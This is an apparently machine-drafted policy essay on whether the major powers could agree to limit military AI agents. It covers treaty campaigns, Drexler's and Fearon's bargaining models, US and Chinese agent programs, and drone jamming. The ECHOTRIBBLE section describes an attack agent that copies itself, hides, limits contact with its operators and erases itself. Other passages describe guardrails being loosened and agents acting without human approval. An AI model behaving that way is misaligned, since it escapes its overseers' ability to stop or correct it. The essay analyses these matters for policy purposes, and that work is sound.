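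In a 2024 study for CSET, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defense experts who questioned whether the People's Liberation Army had the data, networks and testing methods to field AI that it could trust. The army also answers directly to the Communist Party, whose leaders would have political reasons to dislike a machine that chooses its own steps. But Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that some of its thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds. These writings show that people on both sides worry about control, but they are weak evidence of what China's leaders would sign.

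### The Patriot shootdowns

Armed forces that value control have still fielded machines that their own crews understood poorly. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet on its way back to Kuwait and killed both men aboard. In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British inquiry found that the Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognizing threats and had done little to help them spot false alarms. The aircraft's own identification system had probably failed. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had taught crews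 to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

The Patriot was a single-purpose tool that the Army had operated for about two decades, but preferring predictable weapons did not help the Army foresee that the software would misjudge friendly aircraft. Scharre gives a Soviet example from the 1980s, VRYAN, a system meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. Its operators could not check it against a real attack, and KGB officers, whose superiors judged them on how much they reported, fed it bogus data. A general agent would be harder to understand than either system.

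Defenders of the view reply that institutions learn from such failures. Directive 3000.09 now requires much of what the Patriot crews lacked, including controls that operators can easily understand, training in a system's limits, and tests in realistic conditions. The reply is fair, but the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attack, as Patriot batteries do, from the senior reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite clarified the process but imposed no major new limits.

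The Army also kept the Patriot after the shootdowns. It had good reason to change the weapon's software and training, but no reason to give up missile defense. If general agents cause accidents, armed forces may well respond the same way, by adding controls they can adjust or waive themselves. A treaty would require them to give up both the agents and the freedom to change the rules in an emergency.

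## The view that limits can be built without the major powers, or bargained between them

Some people who accept that the major powers are reluctant still think limits on military AI are possible. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want willing states to write a strong treaty that would put pressure on the rest. Drexler wants the leading powers to make a deal with one another because he thinks an AI arms race is too dangerous for any of them to want to continue it to the end.

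### A treaty without the major powers

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

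Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with a Harvard law clinic, makes the fullest case for negotiating outside the CCW, using the landmine ban as a model. In the mid-1990s a CCW conference produced only complicated restrictions on mines, so Canada gathered the states that wanted a ban. Governments could take full part in the final negotiations only if they signed a declaration promising to conclude a treaty by the end of 1997, while others could observe. A two-thirds vote could settle disputed wording, though none was needed. In December 1997, 14 months after Canada's first meeting, 121 states signed the treaty. Norway used much the same method for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

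Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may already have enough states to open negotiations. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 in favor (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), more than the 86 that would make up two thirds of the CCW's membership. A vote in the UN General Assembly could also open negotiations, as one did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports more support for a resolution there, but voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than signing a treaty.

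In the landmine talks, the United States proposed a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners helped to defeat these proposals, and the United States never joined. Human Rights Watch thinks it is worth losing a major power's membership to keep a strong text. A text that every major power can accept can be no stronger than the most reluctant one will allow, and a weak code could make matters worse by legitimizing whatever it doesn't forbid. A strong text sets a standard by which people can judge states that stay out, and those states can join later. Human Rights Watch (2022) also told a CCW meeting that each further year of talks gives developers more time to perfect autonomous weapons and make them commercially viable.

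The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its position on the law of war, which it promotes. In 2021 it asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty again in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In September the ICRC cosponsored a forum where ministers and UN officials asked the November conference to open negotiations, as Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch wanted the same thing that month, so both were still trying to reach a treaty by consensus through the CCW.

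### Pressure on the states outside

A treaty among willing states could put pressure on a state that refuses to join. Stigma makes a weapon embarrassing to use, and companies that sell in member countries may not want to be known for supplying it. Allies' laws can also restrict the holdout, because the landmine and cluster-munition bans forbid members to help anyone else do what the treaties prohibit. If a treaty on general agents had such a clause and Germany joined, the United States could have trouble running its agents on German servers, unless the treaty made an exception for joint operations.

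In the game described earlier, these pressures would work like an addition to *L*, the expected loss from accidents. If *L* is 0.8, a state does best by deploying agents whatever its rival does. A stigma that adds 0.5 brings the total to 1.3, and restraint becomes the better choice if the state is more than 85% sure that its rival will also hold back. The treaty would have helped, but the state would still need good reason to expect restraint from a rival that may not have signed.

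The campaigners also have to assume that the weapon can be stigmatized. Landmine survivors lobbied throughout the negotiations, but an agent inside an enemy's network may leave no victims to photograph. The campaigners must also assume that enough of the countries that make and use the weapon will take part. Human Rights Watch points out that two thirds of the producers and users of cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them. The companies that matter most for general agents are in just two countries.

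The hardest assumption to defend is that leaders can do without the weapon. Every nuclear-armed state stayed away from the negotiations on the nuclear ban. Human Rights Watch counts their absence as an advantage, since they weren't there to resist ambitious provisions, and credits the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear weapons. But none of those states has joined the treaty. If leaders come to see general agents as they see nuclear weapons, a ban written without their states may do little to change their plans.

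The treaty that campaigners want would also not cover most general agents, including the one in the air-defense network, because it concerns weapons that use sensors to select and attack targets. A coalition could use the same method to restrict agents, but it would need a new text and a new campaign.

### Why racing is a bad bet

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) argues that no government can be confident of winning. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do, and a better algorithm can wipe out a lead in chips by cutting the computing power a task needs. AI also does a growing share of the work of improving AI, which speeds up progress and makes sudden leaps more likely.

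A government knows even less about its rival. In 2023 American investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. Each side must wonder what else the other has stolen or planted, and secrecy keeps many analysts from knowing what their own government knows. Even a real technical lead might not win a war, since systems that excel in tests often fail against an enemy who adapts. Governments also cannot predict how long this uncertainty will last, because a breakthrough in surveillance could suddenly expose one side's secrets.

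Drexler thinks a clear lead would also be dangerous. A state that believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was about to lose for good might take extreme measures, including nuclear ones.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025), each state can seek security through defense that it shares with its rival, or seek domination. The paper assigns one state the following numerical payoffs.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
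|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 95 | −100 |
| **State seeks domination** | 100 | Uncertain, between −100 and 100 |

Drexler values domination at only 5 more than cooperation because he expects advanced AI to make both sides so rich that taking the other's share would add little. If a race can end only in victory or defeat, a state must be 97.5% sure of victory for racing to be worth as much as the secure 95 from cooperation, and no state could be that sure given the uncertainties he describes.

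Drexler's conclusion that well-informed states with confidence in each other would therefore cooperate does not follow from his table alone. If the rival cooperates, domination is worth 100 and cooperation 95. If the rival seeks domination, a state does better to seek it too, because even a small chance of winning is better than certain defeat. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation becomes the better choice only if a state that breaks the deal cannot expect to win.

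### Defenses that a rival can inspect

Drexler answers that advanced AI will let both sides build defenses strong enough to make cheating futile. He expects the necessary abilities to arrive roughly in sequence, each depending on the ones before. Software that engineers can prove secure comes early, because AI is already good at writing code and proving theorems. Inspection systems that rely on such software come next, then factories that can quickly produce new designs, and finally defensive weapons in overwhelming numbers.

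Strategists usually ask whether attack or defense has the better technology. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) argues that this question assumes both are built on a similar scale, and that states could agree to build far more defenses than offensive weapons. The space-based shield that Lamb analyzed would need 4,000 interceptors to stop one missile. Such factories might make that affordable, but the shield would still have to fire within seconds. To avoid the spiral that missile defense has already set off, both sides would have to build at a similar pace and let each other verify it.

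To verify compliance, Drexler relies on *structured transparency*, arrangements that let a rival confirm an agreed fact without seeing anything else. For example, instruments designed jointly by both countries might show whether a factory's interceptors stay within an agreed range without revealing how the interceptors work. This would answer Ferguson's objection that inspections give away too much.

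Suppose a state that cheats wins outright with probability *r*, and that otherwise its rival finds out in time and both go back to racing at even odds, worth 0 on average. By Drexler's numbers, cooperating is better if the state's confidence that its rival will keep the deal is greater than 100*r*/95. If cheating would work half the time, the state must be about 53% sure of its rival. If it would work one time in ten, 11% is enough. Good defenses and inspections can therefore replace much of the trust that a deal would otherwise require.

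Drexler concedes in a footnote that his numbers measure material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering lost territory. If a leader valued victory at 200, even a failed attempt to cheat would only bring back a race worth 50 on average. Cheating an honest rival would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 30% chance of success, instead of 95%.

The scheme suits interceptors better than general agents. Inspectors can measure a missile's range, but a cyber agent that defends a network today could be instructed to attack one tomorrow. Drexler's bargain would constrain weapons, and he expects AI services to design and build the defenses. Limiting general agents would take a further agreement, and compliance would be harder to verify.

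### Pressing a rival toward a deal

Drexler thinks governments overlook this option because they assume it is impossible. Military institutions have organized themselves around winning, and each side fears that the other would exploit any step toward cooperation. He proposes *coercive cooperation*, in which one state presses another to accept an arrangement that benefits both. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A state that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning, which is easy to believe because the state would do so anyway. A promise to use nuclear weapons if an ally is attacked is a threat, which an enemy may doubt because carrying it out could be suicidal. Pointing out that an unchecked race could destroy both countries is also a warning.

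Under his plan, armed forces and arms makers would also design, build and inspect defensive systems on a huge scale, so much of what they had invested in the race would keep its value. This makes his bargain easier for a defense ministry to accept than a ban. He calls it unrealistic to demand that governments reverse course now, and wants them to prepare plans for a late "pivot", when rising risks have made them more willing to change.

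The campaigners' case against him is strongest here. While governments wait for the pivot, companies build general agents, armies come to depend on them, and the rule becomes harder to write. Two powers bargaining alone could also agree on limits that protect both of them but leave them free to use agents against everyone else.

Drexler's table suggests an objection to the campaigners' view. In it, a state that cooperates while its rival seeks domination gets −100, the worst result. A treaty that bound America's allies but not China's partners could weaken one side without restraining the other, and governments that feared this would refuse to sign.

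### The commitment problem

An agreement to keep general agents out of their armed forces might suit both the United States and China at first. It could still fall apart, or never be signed, because each could see that the other might soon have reason to break it.

The political scientist James Fearon explained the difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War is costly, so rival states should always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason they fail is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which a settlement would suit both sides, but at least one would have an incentive to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the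 other's promise not to. They cannot build trust over repeated encounters, because the first betrayal would kill one of them.

The same problem arises when power is shifting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2, so war now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to it.

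Next year the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 50%, and war will be worth only 3 to it. Its rival will then demand so much that accepting is also worth only 3. To keep the peace now, the rival can offer at most everything in dispute this year, worth 1, plus next year's settlement, worth 2.7 today. That total of 3.7 is less than war is worth now, so the declining state attacks. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 56%, the offer would be worth 4.24 and it would keep the peace. The rival would promise to be generous later, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

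In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, as Russia's army grew. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had an incentive to push harder there. Powell (2006) traced the different kinds of commitment problem Fearon described to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

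AI could produce such a shift. If AI services speed up their own improvement, the American lead of about seven months could matter far more than it does today. A country well ahead in services could also build general agents quickly, despite any agreement it had signed, and then insist on new terms. A weaker rival that foresaw this might keep a secret program, or attack while it still could. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mostly because of the commitment problem.

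Drexler's proposals deal with part of this. Fearon's model shows that advantages for the defender widen the range of settlements that can last, because striking first gains less. A state that cannot tell who will be ahead also has less reason to attack out of fear of decline. But the defenses Drexler counts on come last in his sequence, and by then states may know who will be ahead. The pivot has to come late enough for the technology to exist and early enough that neither side knows it would win. His advice to begin now with small steps, such as joint work on inspection methods, would make that timing easier to achieve.

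Fearon also noted that a rising state can give away some of its new strength so its rival has less to fear, much as European powers that gained territory once let others make matching gains. A country that led in AI could share its defensive designs. Ronald Reagan made a similar offer at Reykjavik in 1986, telling Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would share its missile defenses. Gorbachev did not take the offer seriously, pointing out that the Americans would not even share their milking machines.

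## Whether militaries want narrow weapon autonomy or general-purpose agents

A state has reason to refuse a limit on general-purpose agents, or to break one in secret, only if it wants such agents. The systems its armed forces buy and build are better evidence of whether it does than officers' statements at conferences, although many announced programs never produce a working system.

The programs differ in breadth and in how long a system can act alone. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do while choosing its own steps. Time acting alone is how long it can go before a person has to approve or check something, which may be much shorter than the time it spends running. A program that watches satellite images all year but sends every finding to an analyst acts alone for only a few seconds at a time, while a drone that hunts for forty minutes after launch does so for the full forty.

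### Weapons

Most of the money goes to systems that rank low on both scales. A *loitering munition*, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to hit, does one job and destroys itself doing it. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $75 billion for drones and ways to counter them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of that money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

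Budgets of this size are a poor guide to how much the military wants agents, because each additional drone costs money while software costs little to copy. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, the supply of forces under attack. The Army unit that builds cyber agents had eight to ten people in August. If each of ten people cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $2.5 million, or about one dollar for every $21,000 in the Pentagon's request.

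On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters meant to speed up the adoption of robotic systems across all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities", which suggests some of the Army's and Navy's independence in buying and training. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which should reach its first working capability by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that in a November 30 memo the team's leaders set a January 7 deadline for sending Trump a nominee for commander. They also wrote that if Congress did not pass the necessary law, Hegseth could delegate powers he already holds.

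The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop an attack than the attack costs. The mission does not mention software that plans campaigns or breaks into networks. According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), the department claims to have already sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran. Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that the Army was also setting up its own autonomy command.

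Autonomy in weapons is likely to stay narrow for practical reasons, whatever policy allows. A small drone's battery lasts minutes or hours, and the drone cannot carry the computers that a large AI model needs. A drone that explodes on its target also doesn't need to plan days ahead.

Militaries look for broader capabilities in the software that directs many drones at once. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, told reporters that the autonomous warfare group was testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies. Such a tool might decide which drones search, relay messages or attack, and reassign them as the enemy shoots some down. If a general AI model does that work, the system commanding the drones may be general-purpose even though each drone is still a narrow weapon.

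### Planning and intelligence

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a six-month deadline for a first demonstration. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Two others build agents, Enterprise Agents for office work and Agent Network for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. The strategy also calls for access to commercial AI models for the department's three million personnel and orders the department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

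Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth ranked slowness above imperfect alignment as a risk, and in the next sentence he ordered officials to measure how fast each project deploys its systems. He did not order them to measure how often the systems do something their users did not intend, so a project leader who delays a release to look for such failures will look worse in the monthly report. The Department of War also decided that exercises without meaningful use of AI would face a budget review. But Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that Hegseth did not cancel the older preference for human control over the use of force, and that commanders could differ in how they reconcile it with the new orders.

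The department launched Agent Network in June 2026, within the six-month deadline. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Software can prepare every step of a strike and still leave the decision to an officer, so this limit can be consistent with the January strategy's phrase about kill chain execution.

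The Army already uses the Maven Smart System for targeting. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's AI draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite video. The user selects the target, looks at which weapons are nearby and compares them by measures such as time to strike. Agent Network's agents go further by doing the searching and drafting themselves and bringing commanders finished options, so an officer still chooses, but the software determines the options.

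Agent Network is therefore fairly broad, but it acts alone only until the next decision. It resembles the planning services that Drexler imagined for senior commanders, as does Thunderforge, a program that supplies planning agents to the US Pacific and European Commands. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a Breaking Defense item about an e-book by Scale AI, an AI vendor with a reason to publicize good results. According to that summary, agents build a simulation in hours that used to take specialists weeks, and planning teams with agents finished mission analysis 36% faster than teams without them, with work that was at least as good. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study that the Pentagon's AI office funded, likewise found that small staffs with agents produce better options faster than large traditional ones. It recommended keeping officers skilled enough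 to check the agents' advice and take over if networks fail.

Much of what soldiers use is more modest. During the Iran war, technical experts sat with US Transportation Command staff and built prototypes of dozens of apps for them (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The Army's new command platform joins more than 40 applications (Axios, 2026, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*). These collections of apps are close to CAIS. Some buyers also want smaller models. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes an agent trained by former soldiers on real military tasks as part of a trend toward custom tools that give users more control.

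Skeptics doubt that agents can do the harder jobs. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each *token*, the word fragment it reads or writes, so it cannot reliably solve a problem that needs more computation than its tokens allow. This is a good reason to distrust an answer that a model gives without running any code, but an agent can also write an ordinary program, run it and read the result.

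A more serious problem for any agreement is that the Pentagon may not know what agents it has. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes a department security official who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. A government that cannot count its own agents would struggle to prove to a rival that it had stayed within a limit, even if it wanted to.

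### Cyber operations

Army Cyber Command is moving up both scales. Within about 45 days of being set up in April 2026, Task Force Lexington, the small unit mentioned above, had trained agents that copied human workflows, DefenseScoop reported in August. By October it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, with an agent in every role, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

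The agents practice in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where mistakes do no outside harm. They then move to the Army's own network, where people retrain them before the next task. Eubank said the command treats each agent like a human beginner and then works out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Armies give young officers more freedom in the same way, but a lieutenant who does well in a small job has usually shown judgment that carries over to a bigger one. It is much less clear that an agent's success on a small task shows such judgment.

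The record so far is also short. Eubank said in October that none of the agents had strayed. Even if all 17 teams he described in August had worked every day until then, that would be only 918 team-days without an incident. This would justify 95% confidence that a team strays less than about once in 300 days of work, so one incident every 18 days across the 17 teams would still be possible. The agents also worked under tight limits, so their record is weaker evidence about what they will do once those limits are looser.

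Project Griffin, the Army's search for agents that respond to attacks on its networks, drew more than 100 proposals, which officials narrowed to two. Administrators will be able to set "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response. If the threshold for cutting off a server is 95%, for example, software that is only 90% confident will need a person's approval. If an administrator lowers the threshold to 85% during an attack, the software can act on the same alarm without approval. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said that agents might respond without a human operator in the future, DefenseScoop reported. Administrators could change such a system's settings within hours of an inspector approving them.

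These agents still defend the Army's own network, where their operators can watch them, but the Army's planned attack agent, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, would work inside enemy networks. The documents Biddle obtained describe a mainly offensive tool that would find its own way through computer systems and disable its targets, permanently or temporarily. Markovic (2026), in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, adds that the project's public page requires it to work "with minimal human oversight". Operators could set in advance what it attacks and where. It could then copy itself to other machines, send as few messages back as possible and erase itself when finished. Nobody outside the program knows whether a working version exists.

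The Army has a reason to remove the operator here that does not apply to missile defense or image analysis. Each message between the agent and its controllers gives the enemy another chance to notice the agent. If an officer approved every move, as in the services version of the attack on the air-defense network, the operation would be slower and easier to detect. Faster approval would not reduce the risk of detection, because the request and the answer would still have to cross the enemy's network.

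Whether ECHOTRIBBLE would be a general agent is debatable. It has an assigned target and is supposed to destroy itself afterward, so Drexler might count it as an agent with a bounded job. But it would choose its own steps, spread, hide and judge when the job was done, all out of its makers' reach. People want to restrict agents because of these qualities. Experts told Biddle that it might pass through a water utility or a small business on its way to a target. An agent restriction that covered only systems with lasting goals would miss ECHOTRIBBLE, so the rule would also have to limit how long a system can act without supervision.

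Agents do not need to be large to do this work. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), an article in a US military cyber journal, reports that agents already plan, order and carry out complex tasks in attack and defense. Eubank's command has chosen not to use the most advanced commercial models because of their cost and the lack of rules for governing them. Finke's cap on computing power might therefore not affect agents like the Army's.

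### China's requests

Outsiders know China's programs mainly through its procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest, follow world events and help commanders plan a response. Another was for general and specialized AI models that would work together on video, speech, text and code.

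Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the army is probably experimenting. The study can't show whether China cares more about weapons or planning software, because it excludes classified documents and leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reported that China prominently displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, drones and uncrewed combat aircraft at its September 2025 military parade, but planning software is harder to display at a parade.

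According to Probasco and her colleagues, China's army also hopes that AI planning tools will make up for weaknesses in its own officers. American generals do not usually admit to this motive. A commander given software for that reason may be slow to overrule it, so human approval could be a weaker check in practice. The army's doctrine of "system destruction warfare" calls for paralyzing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. An agent that kept an air-defense network down for a month would suit that doctrine well, though this does not mean China has one.

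More recent requests concern large language models. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a Chinese unit asked in August 2025 for a system built on a model from the company DeepSeek to translate, extract information and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command an "unmanned cluster", which would put a general model in charge of a group of narrow weapons. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for training, that could connect to such models and included "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter chip export controls and acknowledge that public documents cannot show how widely the army uses AI.

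The best evidence about China is a spying campaign against about 30 targets worldwide, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, which the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. Agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work on their own, according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026). People still made some of the decisions, but the campaign was actually carried out, unlike ECHOTRIBBLE, which may be only a plan.

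### Where the programs fall

The times in this table are estimates from public descriptions.

| System | Breadth | How long it acts alone | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions (several countries) | One combat task | Minutes to hours | In use |
| Swarm control (US, China) | Several linked combat tasks | Up to one mission | In testing or requested |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Finding targets and comparing weapons | Seconds, until a user selects a target | In use |
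| Agent Network (US) | Watching intelligence and drafting options | Until a commander decides | Launched in June |
| Thunderforge (US) | Planning and simulation | Hours, until staff review the work | In use at two commands |
| Project Griffin (US) | Seven kinds of response to an attack | One alarm, depending on settings | Narrowed to two companies |
| Task Force Lexington (US) | One cyber job per agent, a whole team together | One task, until a person checks it | At work on the Army's network |
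| Spying campaign of 2025 (probably China) | Most steps of a break-in | Most tactical steps | Carried out |
| ECHOTRIBBLE (US) | Moving, hiding, copying itself and attacking | Possibly a whole mission | No known working version |

The weapons and planning software support the view that armed forces want predictable tools. The weapons remain narrow, and the planning software has become much broader but still waits for an officer's decision. Systems from other countries fit this pattern. Probasco and her colleagues class Israel's Lavender and Gospel with Maven as decision support, and Russia's most autonomous drones still perform one kind of combat task.

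Cyber operations support the pessimists. Cyber systems are becoming broader and acting alone for longer, and the need for secrecy gives attackers a lasting reason to go further. No government has shown that it has a general agent that can run a month-long campaign by itself, but the American and Chinese armed forces are both working on parts of one. Planning systems could develop the same way. Agent Network could pass an option straight to a swarm without any new abilities if someone removed the commander's approval. That approval is the slow step in the Army's stated aim of "human decisions at machine speed", described in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

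A restriction on AI agents would therefore have little effect on the major powers' weapons and, for now, little on their planning, as long as it allowed AI services that wait for a person. It would constrain them more in cyber attack, where they have the strongest reason to refuse it and where a rival would find cheating hardest to detect.

### What a weapons treaty would miss

The UN talks cover *lethal autonomous weapons systems* (LAWS), the UN's term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments haven't agreed on a legal definition, but Agent Network would fall outside any likely one because a commander selects the target. So would planning agents and the agents that guard the Army's network. ECHOTRIBBLE would choose and attack targets, but those targets are computers, and the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons already exclude cyber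 capabilities. A treaty on LAWS would mostly affect systems at the top of the table, while an agent restriction would mostly affect those at the bottom. Both would apply to swarm control if a general model directed the drones and no person approved the strikes.

A state could therefore sign a strong weapons treaty and keep building general agents without breaking it. The treaty might even increase demand for them. If a person had to approve every strike, the side that prepared its decisions fastest would have the advantage, so armies would want agents that search, plan and recommend continuously. Officers would have less time for each choice, and anything the software left out would affect their decisions more.

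A state's refusal of a weapons treaty is also weak evidence that it would refuse limits on AI agents. A government with $75 billion at stake in drones and defenses against them may block a ban on autonomous weapons to protect those programs. Its planners might still accept a rule that machines must stop and wait for orders, though its cyber commanders would be harder to persuade.

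## Whether a machine can resist the enemy and still obey its own side's stop order

A rule that machines must stop and wait for orders works only if the orders arrive, and in war the enemy tries to block them. *Jamming* drowns out radio signals so that a machine loses contact with its operator or its navigation satellites. In Ukraine both armies jam constantly and have changed their drones because of it. Some changes keep the operator in charge, but others remove the operator's chance to call off an attack.

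### How jamming cuts off a drone

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view craft, which an operator flies by radio while watching the camera feed through goggles. A jammer drowns out the operator's commands by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable targets within 200 to 300 meters and much larger, generator-powered ones to cover whole areas.

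In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) counted how his Ukrainian drone team's flights ended during six months in 2024 and 2025. In 43% of flights, the drone hit its target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and Ukraine's own jammers, which other units had switched on without warning, brought down about 3% more. If the drones lost to enemy jamming had done as well as the rest, about 62% of the flights would have succeeded.

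### Keeping the operator on a cable

One remedy is to stop using radio. A fiber-optic drone receives commands and sends video through a hair-thin glass cable that it unwinds behind it, so jammers cannot block them. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that a Ukrainian radio expert first documented Russian fiber-optic drones in March 2024 and that Ukraine had copied them a week later. In January 2026, fiber-optic drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometers. According to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

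The cable is the best protection for a stop order that either army has found, because the operator can call off the attack until the moment of impact. But the spool is heavy, the cable catches on trees, and a drone that circles its target can tangle its own line. A cable also suits short flights better than strikes on cities hundreds of kilometers away. For those, Russia has used mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes their use in strikes on Kyiv. Mesh networks also keep a link open, but over radio, which an enemy can try to jam.

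### Replacing the operator in the last stretch

With the other remedy, *terminal guidance*, software on the drone controls the end of the flight. CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The operator flies toward the target area while the screen shows the signal strength. If jamming starts, the operator switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. Once the operator locks on to a target, the software flies the drone in without further commands. If the link survives, the operator can still make small corrections.

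In combat the software can recognize a target from about a kilometer away, well beyond a portable jammer's range. At 60 kilometers an hour the drone covers that distance in a minute, so for up to a minute nobody may be able to stop it.

Terminal guidance seems to raise the hit rate substantially, though people have measured it in different ways. CSIS published a comparison in March 2025, which Breaking Defense reported at the time. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an estimate for manual drones that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters. Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* gives figures for fiber-optic drones from Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* gives the most recent official figures.

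| Guidance | Share that reached or hit the target | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 10–20% | CSIS, March 2025 |
| Radio | 30–50% | Ukrainian official, 2024, in GZERO Media |
| Radio | 43% | Jajcay, one team, 2024–2025 |
| Cable, Ukrainian, up to 15 km | 10–30% | Babenko in Militarnyi, undated |
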